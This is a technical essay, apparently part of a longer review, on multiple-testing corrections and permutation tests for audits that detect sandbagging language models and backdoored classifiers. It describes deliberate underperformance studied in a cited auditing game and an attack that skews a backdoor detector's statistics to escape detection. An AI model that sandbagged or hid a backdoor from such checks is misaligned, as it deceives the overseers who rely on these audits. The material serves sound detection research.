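In *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) simulated a particle search over 50 classes of events, ten of which contained a real signal. Without correcting for the number of classes, 85% of searches flagged at least one class with no signal. The Bonferroni correction cut this to 4% but found only 3.4 of the ten signals on average. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate found 4.9 on average and flagged at least one empty class in 22% of searches. Grosso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate when choosing what to follow up, and the family-wise error rate when claiming a discovery.

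The false discovery rate is an average over many audits, so it doesn't limit the share of false alarms in any one audit. *Incoherent Values* (2026), which tests whether language models' preferences are consistent, is too optimistic in treating a 5% rate as a guarantee that only about 5% of declared results are expected to be false. If every model being audited is benign, most audits flag nothing, but in the rest every flagged model is a false alarm.

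### Four procedures on one list

Suppose an auditor has tested six models and has a valid p-value for each. The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and the Šidák correction compares each with 0.0085. Two other procedures sort the p-values from smallest to largest and use a different threshold for each position.

The procedure in Holm (1979), *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6. If the p-value is below that threshold, the model is flagged and the next smallest is compared with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on until one is above its threshold. The threshold can relax because each true detection leaves one fewer model that could cause a false alarm. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate regardless of which models are benign, and it never flags fewer models than Bonferroni.

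The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/6, then flags the models with the k smallest p-values.

| Model | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | all four |
| B | 0.0084 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | Šidák, Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
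| C | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| D | 0.035 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| E | 0.040 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| F | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | none |

Model D misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but the procedure still flags it because model E passes. Papers often report the result as an adjusted p-value. For the i-th smallest of N p-values, this is the minimum of N × p_j/j over all places j from i onwards. Models D and E both get 0.048. Holm's adjusted values can tie in a similar way. In a comparison of nine models in *evalci*, three pairs had the same adjusted p-value of 0.065.

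Holm's procedure gives the same verdict on a single model as Bonferroni, because its first step is the same and the first alarm is enough to decide. Its later steps only help to identify which other copies stand out.

### A search inside each test

All four procedures assume that each p-value is valid. If a result came from a search and its p-value doesn't account for that search, correcting for the number of p-values won't fix that.

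Suppose a study tests 20 benign models that guess on 100 four-option questions. For each model, it takes the best of 500 independent noised copies and calculates the p-value as if that copy had been the only one. The best copy almost always gets at least 33 answers right, so all 20 p-values are below 0.05 and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags every model. The study would report a false discovery rate of 5% when the true rate is 100%. A Bonferroni correction across the 20 models lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0025, which requires at least 39 correct answers. The best of 500 guessing copies reaches 39 about half the time, so the study would still flag about ten models.

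The auditor can fix this by correcting twice, first converting the best copy's p-value p into one for the whole search, which for independent copies is 1 − (1 − p)^500, and then applying one of the four procedures across the models. A best score of 43 has a p-value of 0.00006 as a single result but 0.032 as the best of 500. To keep the chance of falsely accusing any of the 20 models under 5%, the threshold has to be 46 correct answers. Searching within each model raises the threshold from 33 to 43, and testing 20 models adds only three more. Grosso and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a simulated search through six types of particle decay. For one type, scanning over possible masses multiplied the chance of a false alarm by about 100, while searching all six types multiplied it by at most six.

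Tice and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 19 comparisons between standard and sandbagging versions of their models. Each comparison used five improvement ratios from each version and Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads. All 19 differences remained significant after the procedure corrected for the number of comparisons. However, each ratio was already a maximum, in most cases over about 500 noised copies, and the procedure did not correct for the number of copies.

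This comparison can be fair because both versions went through the same search. Luck raises both sets of ratios, and the t-test only checks whether one set is higher. But the comparison is fair only if the search inflates both sets equally when noise reveals no hidden ability. That requires the same number of copies, the same questions and about the same accuracy without noise. Sandbagging breaks the last condition by lowering one version's accuracy. As calculated earlier for 100 questions and independent copies, luck alone gives an average ratio of 1.55 at 25% accuracy and 1.11 at 85%. A t-test on five ratios from each version would usually give a p-value below 0.001, and the difference would survive correction for 19 comparisons.

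An auditor with only one suspect model has no second set of ratios for comparison. A ratio of 1.0, which means that noise didn't improve the model, is a poor substitute. The sweep includes the model without noise, so the ratio can't be lower than 1.0, and a benign model exceeds it if even one noisy copy scores higher by chance. A ratio above 1 is therefore almost no evidence against the suspect, however many other tests the study corrects for. The auditor still needs the comparison with an equally weak benign model, or a credible estimate of its result.

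Correcting the threshold also does not fix flaws in the score itself. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) built a score intended to detect reasoning that a model does not write out. Before they adjusted for answer length, the score was large in five of eight control experiments on single-step arithmetic and factual questions, which need no multi-step reasoning. A stricter threshold might have hidden some of these results, but the score would still have been measuring length.

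### Counting trials that nobody recorded

The formulas require the number of trials, N, which auditors seldom know exactly. They may have tried several layers, prompts, metrics and noise settings before settling on the ones they report.

Particle physicists, who search for new particles as bumps in histograms, have argued about this count for decades because of the look-elsewhere effect. They still require 5 standard deviations before announcing a discovery, a standard that Grosso and colleagues trace to a 1968 survey by the physicist Rosenfeld. He estimated that researchers were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone should yield about three bumps of 4 standard deviations every year, but one of 5 standard deviations only about every 35 years.

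Rosenfeld counted trials across the whole field, but nobody could yet work out the number for an individual result. Gross and Vitells made this calculation practical for searches over a range of masses, using the trial factor described earlier. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported the Higgs boson, its bump was 5.9 standard deviations high at the best-fitting mass, but 5.1 after correcting for a search from 110 to 600 GeV (the unit of mass). Searching that range had made a bump that high about 100 times more likely to appear by chance.

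Even with a formula, someone has to decide which trials count as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues point out that a student might count the masses in one analysis, while the head of a research programme might count all its analyses and a laboratory director might count every experiment there. Physicists usually correct for the single analysis and rely on the high threshold to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues ask every team to state what it scanned and why, so that readers can apply a stricter count.

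AI researchers face the same choice when they define a family of tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) applies Holm's procedure separately to 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on benign ones. Each family has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, but the two together can have nearly a 10% chance. Separate corrections are reasonable if the families answer separate questions. It is harder to defend leaving tests out of the correction because they are not reported in the text. *evalci* corrects for all 36 possible pairs of the nine models it ranks, although it highlights only the eight neighbouring pairs.

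The number of trials may include tests that were never run. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021), a reply to a claimed new particle, counts every test the researchers performed and every test they would have performed if the data had been different. Similarly, an auditor who stops at the third of 32 layers because it gives a striking result should count all 32 if they would have continued after a dull one. The original particle claim used a trial factor of 5, while the reply calculated about 12. The reply could not quantify the choice of datasets and tests because the analysis plan was unknown.

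For a search over model settings, an upper limit on the number of trials is easy to calculate. If an auditor tried 500 noised copies on four benchmarks with three prompts and two scoring rules, that makes 12,000 trials, and the Bonferroni threshold is 4.46 standard deviations, compared with 3.72 for 500 trials. Overestimating the count does little harm because the threshold rises slowly. At these numbers, a tenfold overestimate raises it by only about half a standard deviation.

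When the number of trials is hard even to guess, the auditor can instead report the largest number at which the result would still pass. This is 0.05 divided by the single-trial p-value. For a score of 43, the limit is about 780 trials, so the score passes after a search of 500. It would fail if the auditor had earlier run and discarded another 500 copies with a different prompt, because the total would then be 1,000. For a score of 70, the limit is more than 10^17 trials.

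### Is Bonferroni too strict?

The Bonferroni correction does not account for the correlation between noised copies, so its threshold can be much too high. Grosso and colleagues scanned 350 closely spaced masses in simulated data without a signal. At about 3 standard deviations, the scan multiplied the chance of a false alarm by 50, well below the factor of 350 used in the Bonferroni correction. When the masses were widely spaced, the tests were nearly independent and the correction was accurate.

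Suppose an auditor compares 500 normally distributed trial scores, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, against a fixed threshold. A threshold of about 2.9 standard deviations gives an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. Bonferroni's threshold of 3.72 is stricter than necessary, giving a rate of about 0.5%, and it causes the auditor to miss more detections. A copy whose true score is 3.3 standard deviations above the null mean would cross 2.9 about two times in three, but 3.72 only one time in three.

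Choosing the wrong effective number of trials does more harm when the model is benign. The formula for information about a common mean gives an effective number of only 1.25 at this correlation, which lowers the threshold to about 1.75 standard deviations. Roughly a third of searches on benign models then end in a false alarm. An auditor who knows that the copies are correlated, but not how strongly, is safer using the Bonferroni correction.

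The procedures differ in how much dependence they tolerate:

| Procedure | Error rate it controls | Dependence between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise | Any |
| Holm | Family-wise | Any |
| Šidák | Family-wise | Exact if independent |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery | Independent, or a form of positive dependence |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery | Any |

Šidák's assumption of independence hardly matters in practice, because at a nominal 5% the family-wise error rate can never exceed 5.13%, whatever the dependence between tests. Dependence matters more for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. An auditor who cannot rule out negative dependence can use the *Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure*, which divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For 20 models the divisor is 3.6, which makes real effects harder to detect. Repeating the entire search on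 cases known to lack the effect avoids most of this loss of sensitivity, because the repeated searches contain the same correlations as the original.

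## Permutation tests and controls that repeat the whole search

An auditor with no benign model at hand can sometimes make a substitute from results already collected. If noise makes no difference to a model, the labels "noised" and "original" on its answers are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give searches much like the real one. A *maximum-statistic permutation test* uses this idea:

1. Compute a statistic for every trial, such as each copy's gain over the original model, and keep the largest.
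2. Shuffle the labels in a way that would make no difference under the null model.
3. Recompute the statistic for every trial and again keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Raise an alarm if few of the collected maxima are as large as the original one.

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed shuffling in 1935 as a way to compare two groups. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young turned it into a general method for many tests at once in a 1993 book. *Empirical Threshold Values for Quantitative Trait Mapping* (Churchill and Doerge, 1994) introduced it to geneticists searching the genome for positions that influence a measurable trait. Churchill and Doerge shuffled the trait values among individuals, left each individual's genes alone, rescanned the genome and recorded the highest score, measured as the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In one sample dataset, 5% of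 1,000 shuffled scans had a highest score of at least 2.51, while the 5% threshold for a single position averaged 1.34. Searching the whole genome therefore raised the required likelihood ratio from about 22 to about 320.

Brain imaging researchers have the same problem, because they compare scans at thousands of points. Holmes and colleagues introduced permutation tests to the field in 1996. Few researchers were using them, so Nichols and Holmes wrote a primer, *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002).

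### Why the test needs no formula for correlation

The brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out that a search produces a false alarm exactly when its largest result crosses the threshold. The auditor therefore needs only the distribution of the maximum, and the shuffled searches provide a distribution that already accounts for the correlations. In the genetic case, neighbouring positions remain correlated in every shuffled scan because shuffling the traits doesn't change the genes. Romano and Wolf (2003), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods For Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe this as estimating the dependence implicitly.

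With independent trials, the method gives the same threshold as the Šidák correction, according to *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019). With positively correlated trials, the threshold is lower, and the auditor doesn't have to estimate the correlation. Suppose that every noised copy gets the same 20 of 100 questions right and the same 60 wrong, and guesses on the other 20. The average score is still 25, but the best of 500 copies now averages about 31 instead of 38.7, and the alarm threshold falls from 43 to 34. A best score of 37, which was unremarkable among independent guessers, would be strong evidence here. Shuffling each question's answers among the copies accounts for the correlation automatically, because when every copy gives the same answer, shuffling changes nothing.

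The test does require *exchangeability*, which means that under the null model, relabelling the results must not change their joint distribution. The actual labelling is then one draw from all the possible ones, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing among the most extreme 5%. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove this without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. However, the possible shuffles must form a group, which means that doing one after another always gives another allowed shuffle. Some researchers have used only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new comparison group takes half its members from each old one. The original labelling is not balanced, so it doesn't belong to the set it is compared with, and the test raises too many false alarms.

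Exchangeability applies to all the outcomes jointly, as Corradini, Wright and colleagues (2026) stress in *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing*, so equal averages are not enough. If noised copies and the original are equally accurate on every question, but only the copies' right answers come in clumps, the copies' complete runs are not exchangeable with the original's.

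### The p-value and its resolution

If b of B shuffled searches have a maximum at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The permutation p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that reach the observed maximum. The added ones count the actual search as one of the possible labellings. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles reach the observed maximum, p is 31/1,001, or 0.031. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so an auditor needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05, and at least 399 to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025 for 20 models.

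Many researchers have used b/B instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why this is dangerous. If 30,000 genes have no effect and each gets 1,000 shuffles, about 30 of them will have a p-value of exactly zero and will stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. An auditor who used b/B separately for each of 500 independent copies would get at least one zero in about 39% of searches on a benign model. With the correct formula and a Bonferroni correction, each of the 500 p-values would need at least 9,999 shuffles before it could raise an alarm. Keeping only the maximum removes the need for this correction, because the whole search then has a single p-value.

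Nineteen shuffles are enough for a valid test, but the result depends heavily on which shuffles are drawn. Churchill and Doerge recommend at least 1,000 for a 5% threshold and as many as 10,000 for 1%. With 1,000, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. When each shuffle takes a lot of computation, researchers use fewer and fit a curve to the results. *Determinants of QTL Mapping Power in the Realized Collaborative Cross* fits an extreme-value distribution to the maxima of 100 shuffles, and Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, consider fitting a generalised Pareto tail. An auditor who only shuffles recorded answers seldom needs such shortcuts, because no model has to run again.

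Whole-number scores often tie, and counting every tie toward the p-value reduces the test's power. Corradini and colleagues break ties in the maximum by comparing the second-highest scores. For 500 guessing copies on 100 four-option questions, a best score of 42 has a p-value of 0.071, which is not significant at the 5% level. If the second-highest score is 41, their rule lowers the p-value to about 0.036, because few chance searches have two scores that high. The auditor has to choose this rule before seeing the results.

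### Shuffling the answers of a noised model

The results of a noise test form a grid with one row for each run and one column for each question. Each cell records whether the answer was right or wrong. An auditor can shuffle this grid in two ways.

| | Shuffle within each question | Shuffle whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor moves | Single outcomes, separately for each question | A run's complete set of answers |
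| What stays the same | How many runs got each question right | Which questions each run got right together |
| Main assumption | Questions respond independently to a given noise vector | A noised run is distributed like an unnoised one |
| Runs needed | One per copy and one of the original | Many runs of the original |

Shuffling within questions accounts for some questions being harder than others. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016) describes this kind of stratified shuffling for data that are exchangeable only within groups. But shuffling this way breaks any link between one copy's answers to different questions.

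Suppose an auditor asks the original model and three noised copies the same four questions. Copy A gets all four right, and the original and the other two copies get none right, so the largest gain over the original is four correct answers.

If the auditor shuffles within questions, each question's one correct answer can land in any of four runs, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 arrangements. The largest gain is four only when all the correct answers land in the same copy. This happens in three arrangements, one for each copy, so the p-value is 3/256, or 1.2%. The 256 arrangements already include the actual one, so there is no need to add one to either count. If copy A had got three right and copy B the fourth, the largest gain would be three. The largest gain is at least three in 27 arrangements, so the p-value would be 27/256, or 11%.

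If the auditor shuffles whole runs, there are only four arrangements, one for each run that could be labeled "original". The perfect run counts as a copy in three of them, so the p-value is 75%. This treats the four correct answers as a single chance event, which is right if one accident, such as a change in how copy A processed the instructions, produced all four.

Questions that share a passage can create the same kind of link on a real benchmark. Suppose 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and a copy gets each group entirely right with a probability of one in four and entirely wrong otherwise. The best of 500 copies gets about 57 right, but copies made by shuffling within questions rarely reach 43, so a benign model would usually set off the alarm. The auditor can fix this problem by shuffling each group as a block. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes a similar approach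 in brain imaging, where researchers treat only the people as exchangeable when successive scans of one person resemble each other.

If a noise vector affects the whole benchmark at once, blocks don't help and shuffling whole runs is safer, but this requires more runs of the original. If a single copy stands out, a random shuffle gives that run a "noised" label with probability N/(N + R), for N copies and R runs of the original. Getting this down to 5% takes 19 runs of the original for every copy, equivalent to repeating the whole search 19 times with no noise added. That is 57 runs in the small example and 9,500 for a search of 500 copies.

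Shuffling whole runs takes much less compute if the auditor does it only when retesting the winner. The auditor runs the best copy and the original three more times each. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs belong to the copy, so if the copy's three runs rank highest, the p-value is 1/20. As with any retest of the winner, this p-value needs no correction for the original search. The method works only if the model's answers vary from run to run.

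Both schemes test whether noise makes any difference, not specifically whether it raises accuracy. Suppose a benign model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and noise damages half of 500 copies so badly that they guess. The best undamaged copy scores about 90. Shuffling within questions mixes good and damaged copies into an average of 52.5, and the best shuffled copy scores only about 68. An auditor who compared the best scores directly would raise an alarm even though noise never helped. Comparing gains over the original score instead avoids the error in this case, because the observed gain is about 10 points and the shuffled searches typically gain 15.

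### What a small p-value leaves open

Noise can also raise the accuracy of a benign model that is *under-elicited*, meaning that it can do better than it did but is not hiding anything. This gain is real, so a valid permutation test should detect it. A positive result is therefore evidence that noise raises accuracy, but it does not establish that the model is sandbagging.

More data makes this problem worse. If noise truly raises one benign copy from 25% to 30%, the gain is about 1.2 standard errors on 100 questions and 11.5 on 10,000. On the longer benchmark, the p-value would be tiny even after correcting for 500 copies. The auditor would be almost certain that the copy had improved, but would have no more reason than before to think the model had held back deliberately.

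Shuffling can't separate these explanations because the shuffled data come from the same suspect model. To study the cause, the auditor needs to run the same procedure on a *negative control*, a case that is known not to be sandbagging but resembles the suspect in other ways.

### Sending the control through the selection rule

*Phantom Evidence* is largely an argument about how to run such a control. Kamitani and Shirakawa distinguish whether a result achieves its target from whether it looks convincing. A convincing result multiplies the odds in favour of the target by

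P(convincing, given target present) / P(convincing, given target absent).

A genuine result often has a probability close to 1 of passing the test, so the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how often a spurious result would pass. The paper's main example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from brain activity. Modern image generators produce realistic pictures even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. Realism then multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which multiplies the odds by 90. Making the output look better can therefore add nothing to the evidence.

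For a researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best, the bottom probability is approximately

P(convincing, given target absent) ≈ 1 − (1 − g)^m, where g = (1 − λ)γ + λr.

Here γ is the chance that one clean analysis looks convincing when the target is absent, and m is the effective number of independent analyses. *Leakage* means that information about the correct answer has got into the analysis, for example because someone tuned it on the test data. The degree of leakage is λ, and r is the corresponding chance of a convincing result from a leaked analysis when the target is absent.

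With γ at 2%, m at 20 and no leakage, this gives the 33% from their running example. If λ is 0.1 and r is 0.5, then g = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.932^20, or 76%. If a real effect looks convincing 90% of the time, a convincing result then multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only 1.2.

A control that covers a single analysis would miss all of this. It would measure the 2% and suggest a factor of 45. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this a shallow control. They ask researchers to run the entire procedure, including the rule that picks the winner, on a case without the target. In a noise test, the shallow version adds noise to a benign model once and records the gain. The full version makes 500 noisy copies of that model, tries the same prompts and scoring rules, and keeps the best result.

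They raise the objection that a competent evaluator already measures chance with a permutation test, and agree that their proposal generalises this practice. But a permutation test can also leave out part of the search. Suppose an auditor tries 24 combinations of benchmark, prompt and scoring rule, picks the one with the most striking result, and then shuffles its results 1,000 times. Each shuffle repeats the search over 500 copies but not the choice among 24 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the best of them would be significant at the 5% level 71% of the time on a benign model.

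The remedy is to repeat all 24 searches in every shuffle and record the most extreme result. Gains on a benchmark of 30 questions are not comparable with gains on one of 1,000, so the auditor should convert each search's result to a p-value and keep the smallest from each shuffle. This is Westfall and Young's "minP" procedure, which *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes alongside the version that uses maxima.

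Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that their formula cannot give an exact correction, because there is no unique count of the analyses a researcher might have tried. They also acknowledge that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build, because the features that make a result convincing may be consequences of the target itself. In that case they suggest using several imperfect controls and checking how well they agree. A sandbagging test has the same difficulty, because a benign model with an equally low score may differ from the suspected model in other ways.

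### Randomness that the auditor supplies

Another way to get a trustworthy null model is to build the randomness into the test. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, tried this to catch students who copy homework answers from an AI assistant. For each multiple-choice question with a picture, the teacher secretly picks one of the wrong options at random, then alters the picture very slightly so that an assistant tends to choose that option while a person sees no difference. A student whose mistakes match the secret targets too often probably copied.

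In its simplest form, this design doesn't require any assumptions about how students make mistakes. On a four-option question, the teacher's random draw has a one in three chance of matching whatever wrong option an honest student picks, and it never matches a correct answer. On 20 questions, even an honest student who gets everything wrong has only a 0.09% chance of 14 or more matches. This figure holds even if all students prefer the same wrong answer, because the randomness comes from the teacher.

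The guarantee failed in the actual experiment because Braun and colleagues selected questions after drawing the targets. Most pictures didn't steer the assistants. On three question sets, the assistants chose the target for an average of 8.2%, 3.6% and 1.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The researchers therefore kept the questions where steering worked. Among those, the target is no longer a random wrong option. It may, for instance, tend to be the most plausible one, which would be easier to steer an assistant towards.

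Suppose steering works only when the target is the tempting option, and honest students choose that option in 80% of their mistakes. Then every selected question has the tempting option as its target, and an honest student who gets all 20 wrong reaches 14 matches 91% of the time instead of 0.09%.

Braun and colleagues recognised the problem and based their reported results on five researchers' estimates of how often an honest student would choose each target, rather than on the simple count. They used the highest estimate for each question. With these estimates, their detector catches at least 95% of students who copy throughout from one of three assistants, and flags fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. When they instead assumed a 50% chance for every target, the limit on false flags rose to about 1 in 50. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on judgements about students, which the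 random draw was supposed to make unnecessary.

They propose three ways to restore the guarantee. The teacher can keep every question whether or not steering worked, which would weaken detection. It can use trial data to decide which wrong options are eligible, then draw a fresh target. Or it can record how the selection changed each target's probability and use the corrected probabilities.

An auditor can invalidate a noise test in the same way by discarding unpromising noise vectors, because the ones that remain are no longer a random sample. Suppose the auditor keeps only the best of 500 guessing copies and shuffles its answers with those of the original, question by question. At a nominal 5% level, this test would flag roughly two in three benign models. The auditor can avoid this by screening the copies on separate questions or by repeating the screening inside every shuffle.

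## Estimating the null when no known-good model exists

A permutation test can show that noise changed a suspect model's scores, but not how the same model would have reacted if it were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues could observe this directly by giving Cedar, their broad sandbagger, its password. An auditor has only the suspect model, without a password and usually without a copy from before the behaviour appeared.

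The auditor has to borrow a null model, which might come from other parts of the suspect, clean models with the same ancestry, an unrelated model that the auditor trusts, or data that everyone believes to be harmless. With any of these sources, the auditor is assuming that the borrowed results vary in the same way as the suspect's would if it were benign.

### The other classes of the same classifier

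Backdoor researchers have developed this idea the furthest. A classifier sorts inputs into K classes, such as the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. A typical backdoor makes the classifier assign any image containing the trigger to one target class. If only one class is affected, the other classes show what an ordinary class looks like in that model.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a test. For every ordered pair of classes, they search for a small change to the pixels that moves at least 95% of the images in the first class into the second. A backdoor makes a very small change sufficient, so they score each pair by one divided by the size of the change. The test then has four steps:

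1. Choose a possible target class and set aside the K − 1 scores of the pairs that end in it.
2. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to all the remaining scores. Let G be the fitted probability that a score is at most a given value.
3. Calculate the order-statistic p-value of the largest score that was set aside, 1 − G(max)^(K−1).
4. Repeat this for every class, take the smallest of the K p-values, and convert it to 1 − (1 − p_min)^K.

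Step 3 is the formula for the maximum of K − 1 independent trials, one for each starting class. Step 4 is the Šidák correction for trying K possible targets.

Suppose there are ten classes and the highest score lies at G = 0.995, meaning an ordinary pair would exceed it once in 200 times. Step 3 gives 1 − 0.995^9 = 0.044, which is below 0.05. Step 4 then corrects for the auditor having noticed this class because it was the most extreme of ten. It gives 1 − (1 − 0.044)^10 = 0.36, so more than a third of clean classifiers would have a class at least this extreme. For a final p-value of 0.05, the score would have to lie at about G = 0.9994.

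Xiang and colleagues detected all 18 attacks on each of two network designs and falsely flagged one of 12 clean networks. One false alarm in 12 is compatible with the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, but also with a rate above 30%.

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a later method from the same group, needs no images. It measures each class by its *margin*, the largest lead its raw score can reach over the next-highest class. It searches for the input that maximises this lead from 30 random starting points and keeps the largest result. Training a classifier repeatedly on the same trigger tends to make it far more confident about the target class than about any other. The test drops the largest of the K margins, fits a gamma distribution to the rest, and calculates 1 − G(max)^(K−1).

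This applies the same formula to a different search. Each class now has one number instead of K − 1, so a single correction covers the search over classes, and the final step of the older test isn't needed. Strictly, the exponent should be K, because the suspicious margin is the largest of K margins. With G = 0.995 and ten classes, using K raises the p-value only from 0.044 to 0.049.

*CSO-LLM* extends the method to language models that choose among a fixed set of answers. It searches for phrases that push texts towards a class, then applies the same p-value if there are at least five classes. With fewer classes, it uses a fixed margin threshold of 0.9. The paper's appendix illustrates the choice of threshold with ten clean and ten poisoned models, which the method's intended user doesn't have.

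### What can go wrong with nine numbers

Wang and colleagues write that their p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 when there is no attack, which would be true if G were known. But the auditor estimates G from the K − 1 margins left after dropping the largest. In a clean model, the largest margin is an ordinary one that happened to be high, so dropping it makes the margins look less variable than they are.

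An exact calculation is possible for the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential. Suppose the margins of a clean model are independent exponential draws, and the auditor estimates their mean from the K − 1 smallest. The test raises an alarm if the largest margin is more than c times the average of the rest, where c depends on K. The chance of this is very nearly

K × (1 + c/(K − 1))^(−(K−1)).

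| Classes K | Multiple c at which the test raises an alarm | Actual false-alarm rate | Multiple that would give 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 26% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 17% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 7.6 | 7% | 7.9 |

At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, Wang and colleagues flagged 4 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models (13%), although another table in the paper gives 11.3%. They attribute this to the small number of margins used in the fit. With 100 classes, they flagged none of 30 clean models. These results fit the calculation, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would also flag at least four of 30 clean models about 6% of the time. A stricter nominal rate of 0.5% removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but lowered the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

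The choice of curve matters as well, and nine numbers contain too little information about the far tail to show which curve is right. Suppose the nine remaining margins average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the largest margin is 16. If the auditor matches each curve to that average and standard deviation, the p-value is 0.012 with a normal curve, 0.040 with a gamma curve and 0.059 with a log-normal curve. The auditor's choice of curve therefore decides whether there is an alarm.

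The test also assumes that only one class is affected. Suppose the model in this example has a second backdoor, also with a margin of 16, while the other eight classes still average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. Dropping one of the two high margins leaves the other in the null, which widens the fitted curve. The gamma p-value rises from 0.040 to about 0.3, and the test misses both backdoors. In an "all-to-all" attack, every class is a target, so no ordinary class is left. Wang and colleagues call detection without outside information ill-posed in that case, and suggest setting the threshold from domain knowledge.

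An auditor looking for sandbagging faces the same problem when comparing a model's results across tasks. If a model underperforms only on hacking challenges, those scores may look strange next to its others. The red team in the auditing game expected Cedar to look less suspicious in such comparisons because it underperformed on almost every task.

In other cases, one class of a harmless model really is unusual. Wang and colleagues trained clean models with extra pictures of trucks, and the test still worked with a moderate surplus but raised false alarms with a severe one. They also trained a clean model with a loss function that rewarded a large margin for one class. That model's p-value was 1.2 × 10^(−11), smaller than the 2.7 × 10^(−7) for a backdoored model in another of their experiments. A better estimate of G would not have prevented this alarm, because the class was a genuine outlier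 even though no attacker had tampered with the model.

An attacker who trains the suspect model can also manipulate the null. Wang and colleagues' strongest attack lowered the margin of the target class and raised the margins of all the others. The backdoor still worked 96% of the time, but the p-value was 0.34. The attack requires control of the training, and it took nearly 11 extra hours of training and lowered accuracy by a few points.

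*CSO-LLM* shows that the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the score. On a task with seven topics, the researchers trained 40 clean models, ten for each of four language models. At a nominal level of 5%, a search based on the margin alone flagged all 40, because the p-value treats the topic with the strongest ordinary words as an outlier.

The proposed method adds a penalty for phrases that move the model's internal state in the direction of ordinary examples of the class. A word like "magnificent" in a film review gets a large penalty, while an arbitrary trigger gets a small one. With this score, the version that searches over real words flagged 2 of the 40 clean models, the number expected at a 5% false-alarm rate. A faster version, which searches over continuous vectors instead of words, flagged 6. All three cases used the same p-value formula, so a correct formula for the maximum does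 not guarantee a correct false-alarm rate.

### Efron's empirical null

Geneticists who compare thousands of genes at once have far more data for the same purpose. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed the *empirical null* for them in 2004. Each gene gets a z-score, which should follow the standard normal distribution if the gene has no effect. In real studies, the bulk of the z-scores is often more or less spread out than that, for instance because of unmeasured differences between patients. Efron estimates the centre and spread of the null from the middle of the z-score histogram, assuming that nearly all the genes there have no effect.

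The adjustment can be large. Under the standard normal distribution, a z-score of 4 or more has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. If the middle of the histogram has a standard deviation of 1.5, the same score is 2.7 standard deviations from the center, and the probability of a score at least that high is about 1 in 260.

The backdoor tests drop the most extreme class and fit a curve to everything else. Efron's method fits only the middle, so a few affected cases anywhere in the tail don't distort the fit, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many there are. But the method needs many cases. With nine normally distributed values, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 25%, while with 500 values, an estimate from the middle half alone has a standard error of about 5%. In an earlier example, a 20% error in the standard deviation multiplied the overall false-alarm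 rate by fifteen, so nine values are too few for this approach.

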